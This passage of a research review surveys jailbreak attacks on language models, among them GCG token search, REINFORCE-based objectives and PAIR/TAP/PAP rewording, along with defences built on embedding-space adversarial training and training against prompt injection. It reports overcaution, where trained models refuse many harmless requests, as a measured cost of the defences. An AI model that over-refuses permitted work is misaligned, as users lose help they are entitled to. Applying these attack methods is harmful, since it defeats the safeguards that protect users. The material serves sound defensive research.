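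Xu and colleagues first keep the tokens with the best direction, then choose among those at random, favouring larger predicted gains. Ranking by direction and ranking by predicted gain would give the same order if all the model's tokens were equally far apart. They report that this two-step selection raised success rates and reduced the number of rounds. The full attack succeeded on every tested request for Vicuna, Llama 2 and Mistral, compared with 98%, 54% and 92% for GCG. But it also uses a different loss, and an earlier improvement of GCG reached 100% on all three models without the direction filter, so we can't tell from these results how much the filter contributes.

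### Replacing the gradient with a prediction

A search that uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates should tolerate a fairly inaccurate gradient. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*. They trained a linear regression to predict the gradient from a hidden state partway through the model, which makes the backward pass unnecessary. They then ran GCG with either the predicted or the computed gradient, and in both cases chose among the candidates by their true loss.

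The predicted gradients worked about as well as computed ones. On HarmBench requests, the attack's success rate was 50.9% with predicted gradients and 49.4% with computed gradients for Qwen2.5-3B, 19.4% and 17.2% for Llama 2, and 4.4% and 5.0% for Qwen3-4B. All these differences are within the margin of error. The attack also produced candidates faster with predicted gradients.

The same replacement made embedding-space attacks much less successful. With ten steps of projected gradient descent on Qwen2.5-3B's input vectors, attacks using computed gradients succeeded on 72.1% of the requests that the model normally refused, while those using predicted gradients succeeded on 18.7%. Errors build up from step to step in an embedding-space attack because the vectors move wherever the gradient points, whereas GCG uses the true loss to filter out most of the errors.

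Ciosek and colleagues also tried suffixes made of random tokens, without any search. These succeeded on 5.9% of the HarmBench requests for Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% for Llama 2, so most of GCG's success on Qwen2.5-3B comes from the search. The test doesn't show how much the gradient contributes. Finding that out would require putting random candidates through the same measurements as the ones shortlisted using the gradient.

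### Comparisons with random replacement

Chan and colleagues compared gradient-guided and random token replacements for making ordinary text as improbable as possible to GPT-2. They replaced tokens at up to 30% of positions, using the gradient to shortlist 50 candidates for each position and choosing the one that raised the negative log-likelihood most. The negative log-likelihood rose from 3.92 for the original text to 11.03 with guided replacements, compared with 8.52 with random tokens at the same positions. Guided replacements also worked better than random ones in the other five models tested.

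Most of that advantage seems to come from measuring the candidates. When Chan and colleagues tried only the best-ranked token at each position, the result was 8.91, just 0.39 above random replacement. With shortlists of 100 tokens, it was 11.65. Measuring fifty random candidates in the same way might also have worked well, but the comparison doesn't include that.

In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who had earlier developed the simplex method, made this comparison for jailbreaks. They ran GCG on Llama 3 8B with candidates drawn either from the gradient's shortlist or at random. Random candidates did worse under both selection rules tested, so the gradient helped the search.

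Gradients aren't essential, though. In Thapliyal's tests of a jailbreak detector, token replacement worked almost as well without gradients as with them. Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, searched without gradients and also left out the request, so nothing in the prompt besides the searched tokens could mention the harmful subject. They started with 100 exclamation marks, tried five random tokens at one position at a time, and kept the best one if it made a harmful target opening more likely.

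With up to 100,000 loss measurements per target, this search succeeded on 52% of 50 targets for Gemma-7B, 62% for Llama 2, 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and 90% for Mistral-7B. GCG in its standard configuration makes about 256,000 measurements. An attack counted as a success if a judge model gave a reply top marks for both harmfulness and relevance to the target. The judge scored replies from throughout the search and the best one counted, so the search had many chances to succeed. Rando and Vaiter note that an earlier random search reached 100% with far fewer measurements by adding a suffix to a well-designed prompt. The wording around the suffix can therefore matter more than how the attacker chooses the suffix's tokens.

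### A failed search and an easy one

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, showed that a failed search can be misleading. Before GCG, they tested two existing methods, ARCA and GBDA, on three models. The attacker could change up to 30 tokens of a user's message in a chat and had to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens.

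When the adversarial tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna, the only one of the three with safety training. GBDA succeeded 16%, 10% and 1% of the time. Placing the tokens before the question made both methods less effective on all three models.

The low figures for Vicuna could mean that safety training worked or that the attacks were weak. To tell these explanations apart, Carlini and colleagues needed problems with known solutions. They put different token sequences in front of text from Wikipedia, trying every possible sequence or, when there were too many, up to a million random ones. They recorded which token GPT-2 produced next and looked for outputs that appeared only about once in a million tries. For example, GPT-2 almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", but if there is an opening bracket before "Barack",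 it might produce a closing bracket instead. They then tested whether the attack could find any sequence of the same length that produced each rare output.

The tests were built so that brute force solved all of them. ARCA solved 11.1% and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, which should have made the tests much easier, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. The methods didn't get equal effort, since brute force could take a million tries, and the target outputs were rare but not toxic. But both attacks did this poorly on GPT-2, the easiest of the three models to attack, so their failure on Vicuna was hardly evidence that Vicuna was robust.

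Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept images. They began with an image of random pixels and used projected gradient descent to make a toxic phrase likely, with practically no limit on the size of the change. The attack succeeded every time on all four models tested. The average Euclidean change to the image was between 0.86 for LLaVA, the most vulnerable, and 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. (The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others, but these distances imply a factor of three to five.)

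An image gives the attacker a nearly continuous input. Each step can be small enough for the gradient to be accurate, and the image never has to be converted into tokens. The attacker can reach only the vectors that the image encoder produces, but those were enough for the attacks to succeed in these models. Adding image input to a language model therefore lets attackers avoid the obstacle that makes text attacks difficult, and a low success rate for text attacks is not evidence that the model resists image attacks.

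From the two sets of results, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search might also make safety-trained models produce harmful output. GCG confirmed this within months. Its success supports their warning about weak searches more than their reasoning from vectors to text. They argued partly that since harmful input vectors exist, harmful text may exist too, but such text could have existed even if that inference was unsound.

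More computing power can also turn a failed search into a successful one. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran GCG for different numbers of rounds, mainly against models trained for classification tasks such as spotting spam. The success rate rose smoothly with computing power. A test that stops after a fixed number of rounds therefore measures robustness only against attackers who run no more rounds than that.

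### A likely opening and a harmful answer

A search can reach a low attack loss and still get nothing harmful. The usual loss covers only the target opening, T. The probability of a harmful answer is

P(harm) = P(T) × P(harm | T) + P(not T) × P(harm | not T)

The search raises P(T), the probability that a reply opens with T, but does not optimize for whether the reply is harmful. If it raises P(T) to 60%, but only 5% of replies with that opening and 1% of other replies are harmful, then 3.4% of all replies are harmful.

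Geisler and colleagues give an example of this kind from Gemma 1.1 7B. GCG found a suffix that gave the target opening a probability above 60%, but the model completed the reply harmlessly. Xu and colleagues describe models that follow the opening with a refusal, or write a harmless program with a dangerous-sounding name. In the tests by Carlini and colleagues, Vicuna once produced the required swear word and then wrote that it was only joking. This counted as a successful attack because the test checked only for the word.

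To address this, Geisler and colleagues replaced the target opening with the model's actual replies. In each round, the model generates replies to the current prompt, and a judge model gives each a harm score between 0 and 1. The goal is to maximise the expected score. The attacker can't take the gradient of this directly, because choosing tokens is a discrete step, but the REINFORCE method from reinforcement learning provides an estimate:

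Σᵢ (rᵢ − bᵢ) ∇ log P(yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is a reply, rᵢ is its score, and bᵢ is the average score of the other replies. If four replies score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first gets a weight of 0.8 and the others about −0.27 each. The search then makes the harmful reply more likely and the harmless ones less likely, whatever words they begin with. Early in the search, sampling alone would rarely produce a harmful reply, so the set also includes the usual target opening and, after harmful replies have been found, the most likely one so far.

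The table shows success rates on 200 HarmBench requests, with one greedy reply per request.

| Model | GCG, target opening | GCG, actual replies | Simplex method, target opening | Simplex method, actual replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

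The new objective helped in every case, and the old one had made several models look much safer than they were. Against Llama 3 with circuit breakers, the new objective raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 23%. The rate reached 50% when the search started from the undefended model's harmful replies, but this figure covers only requests that had drawn such replies.

Some of GCG's improvement could come from exploiting the judge's mistakes, because the same judge guided the search and scored the result. The simplex method used a different judge during the search and still improved considerably on most models, so such mistakes are unlikely to explain all of the improvement. Geisler and colleagues also found no systematic problem in randomly chosen replies.

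In one run on Llama 3, the loss for the target opening fell at first, then rose again after the model's reply had become harmful. In a search for the target opening, this rise would have looked like a setback, even though the attack had already worked.

The choice of objective also mattered more than the gradient. Selecting among random candidates by the model's actual replies worked far better than standard GCG, which uses gradients to shortlist candidates and the target opening to select among them. The gradient of the target-opening loss still worked surprisingly well for shortlisting when the selection was based on actual replies. Geisler and colleagues suggest that with hundreds of varied candidates in each round, some are likely to be good anyway.

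### Prompts that need no gradient

Many jailbreaks use neither gradients nor token-by-token search. People write role-play scenarios and false justifications by hand, and the PAIR attack rewrites requests using only the target model's replies as feedback. TAP is similar but develops several rewordings at once and drops the unpromising ones. Both attacks work on closed models.

In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, PAIR and TAP did nearly as well as GCG on two of the models. On Vicuna, PAIR and TAP each succeeded on 94% of requests and GCG on 98%. On Mistral, PAIR succeeded on 90%, and TAP and GCG each on 92%. But on Llama 2, PAIR succeeded on only 10% and TAP on 4%, while GCG succeeded on 54%. A model can therefore resist rewording fairly well and still be vulnerable to a token search, so testing it against one kind of attack doesn't show how well it resists the other.

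Rando and Vaiter found that the models gave their adversarial token sequences far lower probability than ordinary text, and suggest that a filter could use this to detect them. Such a filter would miss a persuasive request in fluent English.

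## Whether training on embedding perturbations protects against text attacks

A model that learns to keep refusing while someone perturbs its embeddings may also refuse when someone attacks it with text. Developers would like this to work because perturbing embeddings takes much less computation than searching for adversarial text.

In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues developed a widely used form of continuous adversarial training that stopped some text attacks almost completely. The spacing of tokens gives little reason to expect this result. They limited the change to each token's embedding to between 5% and 30% of the average embedding length, depending on the model. In the imaginary model used earlier, that is about 0.06 to 0.4, while the halfway point to a typical other token is 0.9 away. The model therefore trains on vectors that belong to no other text.

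### The objective and one training step

Adversarial training has two nested parts. An inner search looks for the perturbation δ that does the most damage, and an outer optimisation adjusts the model's weights θ to limit that damage:

min over θ of the average over examples of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For an image classifier, L is the loss on the correct label y, and any wrong label will do for the attacker. A jailbreak needs a particular kind of wrong answer. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore give each training example three parts: a harmful request x, a harmful answer ŷ, and a refusal y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". One training step goes as follows:

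1. Look up the embeddings of x and take ten gradient steps that make ŷ more likely, keeping each token's perturbation within ε.
2. At the perturbed embeddings, compute −log p(y) + log p(ŷ), which is low when the refusal is likely and the harmful answer is not.
3. Add a usefulness term, which is −log p of the answers in some ordinary conversations, with no perturbation.
4. Update the weights to lower the total.

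Suppose the inner attack raises the probability of the harmful answer to 0.2 and lowers the refusal's to 0.01. The loss in step 2 is then 4.6 − 1.6 = 3.0. If training lowers the harmful answer's probability to 0.001 and raises the refusal's to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.7 − 6.9 = −6.2.

The loss term for the harmful answer has no minimum, so training can keep lowering it by making that answer's already negligible probability even smaller. In early experiments this term tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore count further reductions in the refusal and harmful-answer terms at a thousandth of the usual rate once those terms pass a set value, and train on seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

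They also tested a version called CAPO, which needs no ordinary conversations. It uses the ratio of the probability of a refusal to that of a harmful answer, and measures how much the log of this ratio increases from the original model on the unperturbed request to the new model under attack. The loss is the squared difference between this increase and a target. At their usual setting the target is 2, so the loss is lowest when the ratio is e² ≈ 7.4 times its original value, and it rises if the ratio grows further.

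Training on embedding perturbations takes far less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that runs the GCG token search inside the training loop. R2D2 makes 2,570 forward and backward passes to update one adversarial suffix, compared with 20 for a continuous attack. Over a whole training run, Xhonneux and colleagues count about 166 million passes for R2D2, 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for the basic version. The 299-fold reduction they highlight is for CAPO, and the reduction for the basic version is about 708-fold.

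### What the 2024 models resisted

The table shows attack success rates on 40 HarmBench requests before and after the basic training. The last column is a score out of 10 for the quality of ordinary conversation. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to evolve readable prompts.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 5.8 → 4.6 |
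| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 8.1 → 7.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 6.7 → 5.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% | 7.3 → 5.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 6.3 → 6.0 |

The perturbations were responsible for the improvement, at least against GCG. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with the CAPO loss, GCG's success rate fell by 52.5 percentage points with perturbations and by 2.5 points, or one request out of 40, without them.

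They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under GCG, and suggest that the continuous attack, which takes less compute, could replace GCG in testing. The evidence is thin, because the reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of that size gives with only four data points, and all the points come from variants of Gemma. An embedding-space attack of unlimited size still broke every model, so the training doesn't protect open-weight models from the people who run them.

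Standard knowledge tests missed much of the usefulness that the models lost in training. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell by less than 4 points, but such tests usually leave out the chat format in which the models learned to refuse. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked the same 5,700 questions in chat format, the original models refused none, the trained Zephyr refused 217, and the R2D2 model refused 308. After training, Phi-3-mini answered 65% of 40 harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, down from 97.5%.

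Some of the refusals depended only on phrasing. The R2D2 model refused a direct instruction to tell a story but told one when the request included "Could you please". The same phrasing also got it to explain how to build a bomb.

### Attacks that rewrite the request

The 2024 results had already shown a gap under PAIR, and *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) measured it with more attacks of this kind, including TAP and PAP, which rewrites a request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. Each cell below gives three figures, for the undefended model, for continuous training alone, and for the new method, MixAT. "Any attack" is the share of 40 requests on which at least one attack succeeded. The last column is the share of 250 harmless requests answered from XSTest, which tests for excessive refusal.

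| Model | GCG | PAP | TAP | PAIR | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 85 / 12.5 / 12.5% | 87.5 / 25 / 0% | 85 / 27.5 / 0% | 97.5 / 55 / 0% | 100 / 67.5 / 15% | 99 / 50 / 74% |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.5 / 7.5 / 22.5% | 45 / 30 / 0% | 47.5 / 47.5 / 2.5% | 67.5 / 70 / 2.5% | 90 / 82.5 / 25% | 98 / 48 / 40% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70 / 5 / 5% | 57.5 / 30 / 0% | 75 / 62.5 / 5% | 82.5 / 72.5 / 7.5% | 100 / 92.5 / 15% | 99 / 52 / 40% |
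| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 / 12.5 / 7.5% | 60 / 27.5 / 0% | 87.5 / 40 / 0% | 97.5 / 65 / 2.5% | 100 / 82.5 / 7.5% | 99 / 42 / 47% |

On Llama-3-8B, training on embedding perturbations cut the success rate of GCG from 47.5% to 7.5% and that of handwritten jailbreaks from 82.5% to 5%, but it made no real difference to TAP or PAIR. GCG leaves the original request intact and adds a suffix, and handwritten jailbreaks usually place the request inside a prepared template. TAP and PAIR instead reword the request.

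MixAT deals with this by changing where the perturbations start. In half of the training batches, it first rewrites the request with PAP, then looks for a perturbation within radius ε of the rewritten text. If R(x) is the set of rewordings of a request x, the model trains on points R(x) + δ instead of only x + δ. Training on rewordings and perturbations in separate batches worked less well, and at least one attack succeeded on 22.5% of requests for Zephyr and 37.5% for Llama-3-8B.

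Training on rewordings alone didn't protect against every attack either. On Zephyr, training on PAP rewordings without perturbations cut PAP's success rate to 2.5% but left GCG's at 55%. On Qwen2.5-32B, for every request, at least one attack still worked, so continuous perturbations add protection that these rewordings don't.

Adding rewordings took little compute. Dékány and colleagues estimate that training Zephyr took about 8 GPU-hours with MixAT, 13 with continuous training (which ran for more steps) and 128 with R2D2. R2D2 therefore used about ten times as much compute as continuous training, well below the 299 or 708 times implied by counting passes. When Dékány and colleagues prepared all the text attacks in advance on the original model, instead of updating them as the model changed during training, the share of requests that at least one attack broke doubled.

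The exact rates may be unreliable. Xhonneux and colleagues list PAIR's success rate as 60% against R2D2 (40% in their text) and 10% against their own Zephyr model. Dékány and colleagues tested the publicly released versions of both and got the opposite ranking, with 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against the Zephyr model. PAIR's settings can affect its success rate as much as the defence does. The difference between GCG and the rewriting attacks is more reliable, because it appears in all four models in the table.

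### The distribution gap

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain such failures by distinguishing two sources of error. The training set may contain too few kinds of harmful request, or the inner search may fail to find the worst perturbation around each one. Training on embedding perturbations addresses the search but adds no new kinds of request. A request rephrased in the past tense or translated into another language may therefore get through, even though nobody has optimised it against the model.

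To find more prompts, Hu and colleagues used a diffusion language model, which fills in missing tokens anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. They fixed a harmful answer and had the model fill in prompts that could have produced it. They generated 1,000 prompts for each type of harm, kept the 16 that worked best on the target model, and applied continuous adversarial training to those. They call this method distributional adversarial training (DAT).

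The same way of writing prompts also works as an attack, called inpainting. On Llama-3-8B, it succeeded on 98% of 100 harmful requests without a defence and on 88% after continuous training. The same training reduced the success rate of GCG from 39% to 4%, and that of Best-of-N, which tries many randomly altered copies of a request, from 99% to zero. Inpainting still succeeded on 77% of requests after MixAT with GCG added to its training, and on 32% after DAT. At least one of the five attacks succeeded on 36% of requests after DAT, compared with 88% after continuous training.

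When a version was trained on the diffusion prompts without perturbations, inpainting succeeded on only 23% of requests, slightly less than with DAT, but Best-of-N succeeded on 88% and GCG on 20%. The diffusion prompts protected against new wordings, but protection against small changes to a given wording came from the perturbations.

The size of DAT's advantage partly reflects the choice of test, because inpainting prompts resemble DAT's training data and the other defences weren't trained on prompts of this type. Against PAIR, which neither method trained on, the attack success rate was 13% with continuous training and 8% with DAT on Llama-3-8B, and 14% and zero on Qwen2.5-14B. Still, raising the number of training prompts per type of harm from 1 to 16 lowered inpainting's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 prompts gave much less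 protection than training on the 16 most effective.

Hu and colleagues also prove that the average worst-case loss on real harmful prompts differs from the loss on generated ones by at most 2Mη. M is the largest possible loss, and η measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the distribution of generated prompts differs from that of real ones. If η is 0.1, the two losses can differ by up to a fifth of M. Nobody can measure η for natural language, so the theorem supports the method's logic but doesn't provide a guarantee for any particular model.

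### Giving hard examples more weight

In May 2026, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, changed how training combines its examples. The usual objective takes a plain average of the losses, so many easy examples can hide a few on which the attack still works. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average with

τ log( average of exp(Lᵢ/τ) )

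where Lᵢ is the loss on example i. Lowering this quantity amounts to training with weights proportional to exp(Lᵢ/τ). If three examples have losses of 1, 1 and 4, then at τ = 1 the hardest gets 91% of the weight, and at τ = 10 it gets 40%. The method comes from asking for the worst weighted average among all weightings within a set Kullback–Leibler divergence of equal weights. WARDEN can recompute τ for each batch from this limit.

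Recomputing τ was important. Zhang and colleagues tested Mistral-7B with 40 HarmBench requests, which they posed directly and through handwritten jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. With ordinary CAPO, the average attack success rate was 44%. WARDEN reduced this to 21% when it recomputed τ, but with a fixed setting the rate was 54%, higher than with ordinary CAPO, which does no reweighting.

Some of the gains came with more refusals of harmless requests. On Zephyr, WARDEN lowered CAPO's average attack success rate from 23% to 12%, but the model answered only 47.5% of simple harmless requests, down from 97.5%. On Llama-3-8B, one version stopped all four attacks but answered only 65% of harmless requests, while another answered all the harmless requests with an attack success rate of 4.5%.

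The four attacks don't include PAP, TAP or PAIR, the attacks that continuous training mainly misses, so these results don't show whether reweighting helps against them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that emphasising hard examples within the training set doesn't guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

### A theory from in-context regression

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give what they describe as the first theoretical explanation of why protection carries over from embeddings to text. They prove their result for a much simpler system than a chat model, with these assumptions:

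- **The model** is a single layer of linear attention, with no softmax.
- **The task** is regression. Each prompt contains N solved examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ = w·xᵢ for a hidden vector w that changes from prompt to prompt. The model has to predict y for a new x.
- **The embedding** multiplies each x by a matrix W. Training perturbs each Wxᵢ by up to ε.
- **The attack** changes the last M examples, moving each xᵢ by up to ρ before the embedding step. This stands in for an adversarial suffix.
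- **The training** minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, from a convenient starting point, because the loss itself is too hard to solve exactly.

If σᵢ are the singular values of W and σ_min is the smallest, Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under attack is at most

O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

where O( ) hides constant factors. The first term shrinks as the training radius ε grows. They conclude that perturbing embeddings during training protects against changes to the input itself.

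Their formula for the trained model shows that it becomes robust by responding less to its examples, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. With one-dimensional inputs of variance 1, many examples, and an embedding that multiplies by s, the prediction is approximately the correct answer times s²/(s² + ε²). At s = 1, this factor is 1 without adversarial training, 0.5 at ε = 1 and 0.1 at ε = 3. The effect of an altered example shrinks by the same factor. At a very large radius, the model predicts zero for everything, much as a chat model could resist attacks by refusing every request. The bound's unspecified O(1) term hides this loss of accuracy.

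The bound also depends on how evenly the embedding matrix stretches different directions. With ε = 0.5, the fraction in the bound is about 129 if the singular values are 2 and 0.5, but about 1.9 if both are 1. Fu and Wang therefore modified ordinary continuous training by adding a penalty on the variance of the matrix's singular values.

### From continuous inputs to a vocabulary

This theory can still apply to text attacks, even though it lets inputs change by any amount and a text attacker has to choose whole tokens. Fu and Wang point out that if tokens are written as one-hot vectors, the embedding step is multiplication by a matrix, as in their model. Replacing one token with another moves the one-hot vector by exactly √2. A guarantee that covered every continuous change of that size would also cover every token swap, because the swaps are among those changes.

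A bigger problem is that Fu and Wang's model is linear. Its prediction changes in proportion to the change in an example, so training that halves the response to a tiny perturbation also halves the response to a large one. A deep network can be insensitive to tiny perturbations of a harmful request and still react sharply to a token 1.8 away. The theory explains protection at that distance only by assuming linearity, and language models aren't linear. The proof also assumes that inputs follow a bell curve, which one-hot vectors don't, and its attacker alters examples already in the prompt instead of rewriting the request.

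Fu and Wang test the singular-value penalty on six models and six attacks. Four of the attacks search for tokens, and two rewrite or wrap the request. Ordinary continuous training reduced attack success in 35 of the 36 combinations. Adding the penalty lowered attack success further in 18, raised it in 13 and made no difference in 5.

Even the 18 improvements are hard to attribute to the penalty, because the version with the penalty also gave the adversarial loss a fifth of its usual weight. Changing the penalty's strength from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect on the two models tested. Every model was trained with the same radius, 0.05, so the experiments don't test the prediction that a larger radius gives more protection. Xhonneux and colleagues did vary the radius, but they report more robustness at larger radii in their main text and less in their appendix.

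The models became much less useful in these experiments. A judge model had preferred the original Mistral-7B's answers to those of an older reference model 91% of the time. After continuous training, this fell to 16%, or 29% with the penalty. For Vicuna-7B, the rate fell from 77% to 37%, or to 65% with the penalty, but all six attacks succeeded slightly more often with the penalty than without it.

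### A contrary result from prompt injection

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) had less success with continuous perturbations in *SecPO*. They wanted to protect models against prompt injection, and perturbed embeddings because the fastest gradient-based text attacks take about a minute of GPU time per example. The continuous attack was faster, but they didn't find it effective for training. Across six configurations, prompt injections still succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% for an existing defence trained on fixed text.

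Resisting prompt injection differs from refusing harmful requests because the user is honest, and the model has to ignore the planted instructions while still using the rest of the document to do what the user asked. A model can give the same refusal at every point near a harmful request in embedding space, but the right reply to an injected document depends on the document and the user's request. Jailbreaks may therefore be easier to defend against with continuous training, though nobody has compared the two tasks directly.

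The 1.8% equals the fixed-text defence's score on a set of six ready-made injection templates, so the comparison probably used that set. An undefended Llama-3.1-8B fails on 98.1% of those examples, so every continuous configuration had a low failure rate, and the disputed difference is a few percentage points. Fixed-text training has an advantage on that set because it uses similar templates.

Low scores on this test are weak evidence of security. When Chen and colleagues allowed a genetic search 800 attempts per example, it beat the same fixed-text defence 89.1% of the time. So the small difference on templates doesn't show which method would do better against a determined attacker. It is, however, a reason not to assume that embedding perturbations improve on ordinary text data for every task.

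Training on strong text attacks worked much better. Chen and colleagues adapted PAIR to make up to 240 attempts at each training example, which took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors for Llama-3.1-8B. Training on these attacks reduced the genetic search's success from 89.1% to 29.2%. A new loss, which compares the model with the original model's behaviour on the clean document, reduced it to 12.3%. CAPO had already used the unperturbed request in the same way. Chen and colleagues then reused the saved injections to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B, and success fell from 93.7% to 13.3%. Precomputed attacks worked well here, unlike in the MixAT experiments, perhaps because the search had already adapted them to a model during that model's training.

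### Why the protection is partial

The most direct explanation is that training makes refusal change more gradually as the embeddings of a harmful request change, so a small perturbation no longer turns it off. This fits the finding that CAPO didn't stop GCG when training included no perturbations. It doesn't explain why the training also protects against GCG suffixes, whose embeddings lie well outside the training radius. Lower sensitivity also doesn't guarantee much protection. JaSMin made vision transformers considerably less sensitive but only modestly more robust.

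At least some of the protection is real, because it also holds against attacks that don't use gradients. Best-of-N's success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 99% to zero, and handwritten jailbreaks became much less effective. GCG's failures alone would be weaker evidence, because smoother models might give misleading gradients that keep it from finding jailbreaks that still exist. The re-evaluation of circuit breakers makes this a reasonable suspicion.

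Best-of-N also suggests that the training changes how the model represents requests internally. Its random changes to capitals and spelling can move the embeddings a long way while leaving the request readable. A model that resists these altered copies probably relies on features they share in its later layers. Perturbing the embeddings might teach the model to use such features, but a thorough rewording could still remove them. This would explain why the training works against suffixes and scrambled text but fails against PAIR. None of the six papers tests this explanation directly. A researcher could test it by measuring whether hidden states for suffixed, scrambled and reworded requests move closer to those for the plain request during training, and whether the model refuses the requests whose hidden states move closest.

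A simpler possibility is that the models refuse more requests of every kind. This clearly happens to some extent, since continuous training roughly halved the share of XSTest requests that models answered. Overrefusal may also explain why PAIR succeeded only 12% of the time against Fu and Wang's Mistral-7B, which had lost most of its usefulness, but 77.5% of the time against the older Mistral that Xhonneux and colleagues trained.

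But more refusals can't fully explain the added robustness. Gemma-2B trained with CAPO still answered all 40 simple harmless requests, although GCG's success rate had fallen from 70% to 17.5%. MixAT made Zephyr more robust and more willing to answer harmless requests than continuous training did. In Hu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, the models trained with continuous training and DAT had the same XSTest score, yet inpainting succeeded on 88% of requests to one model and 32% to the other.
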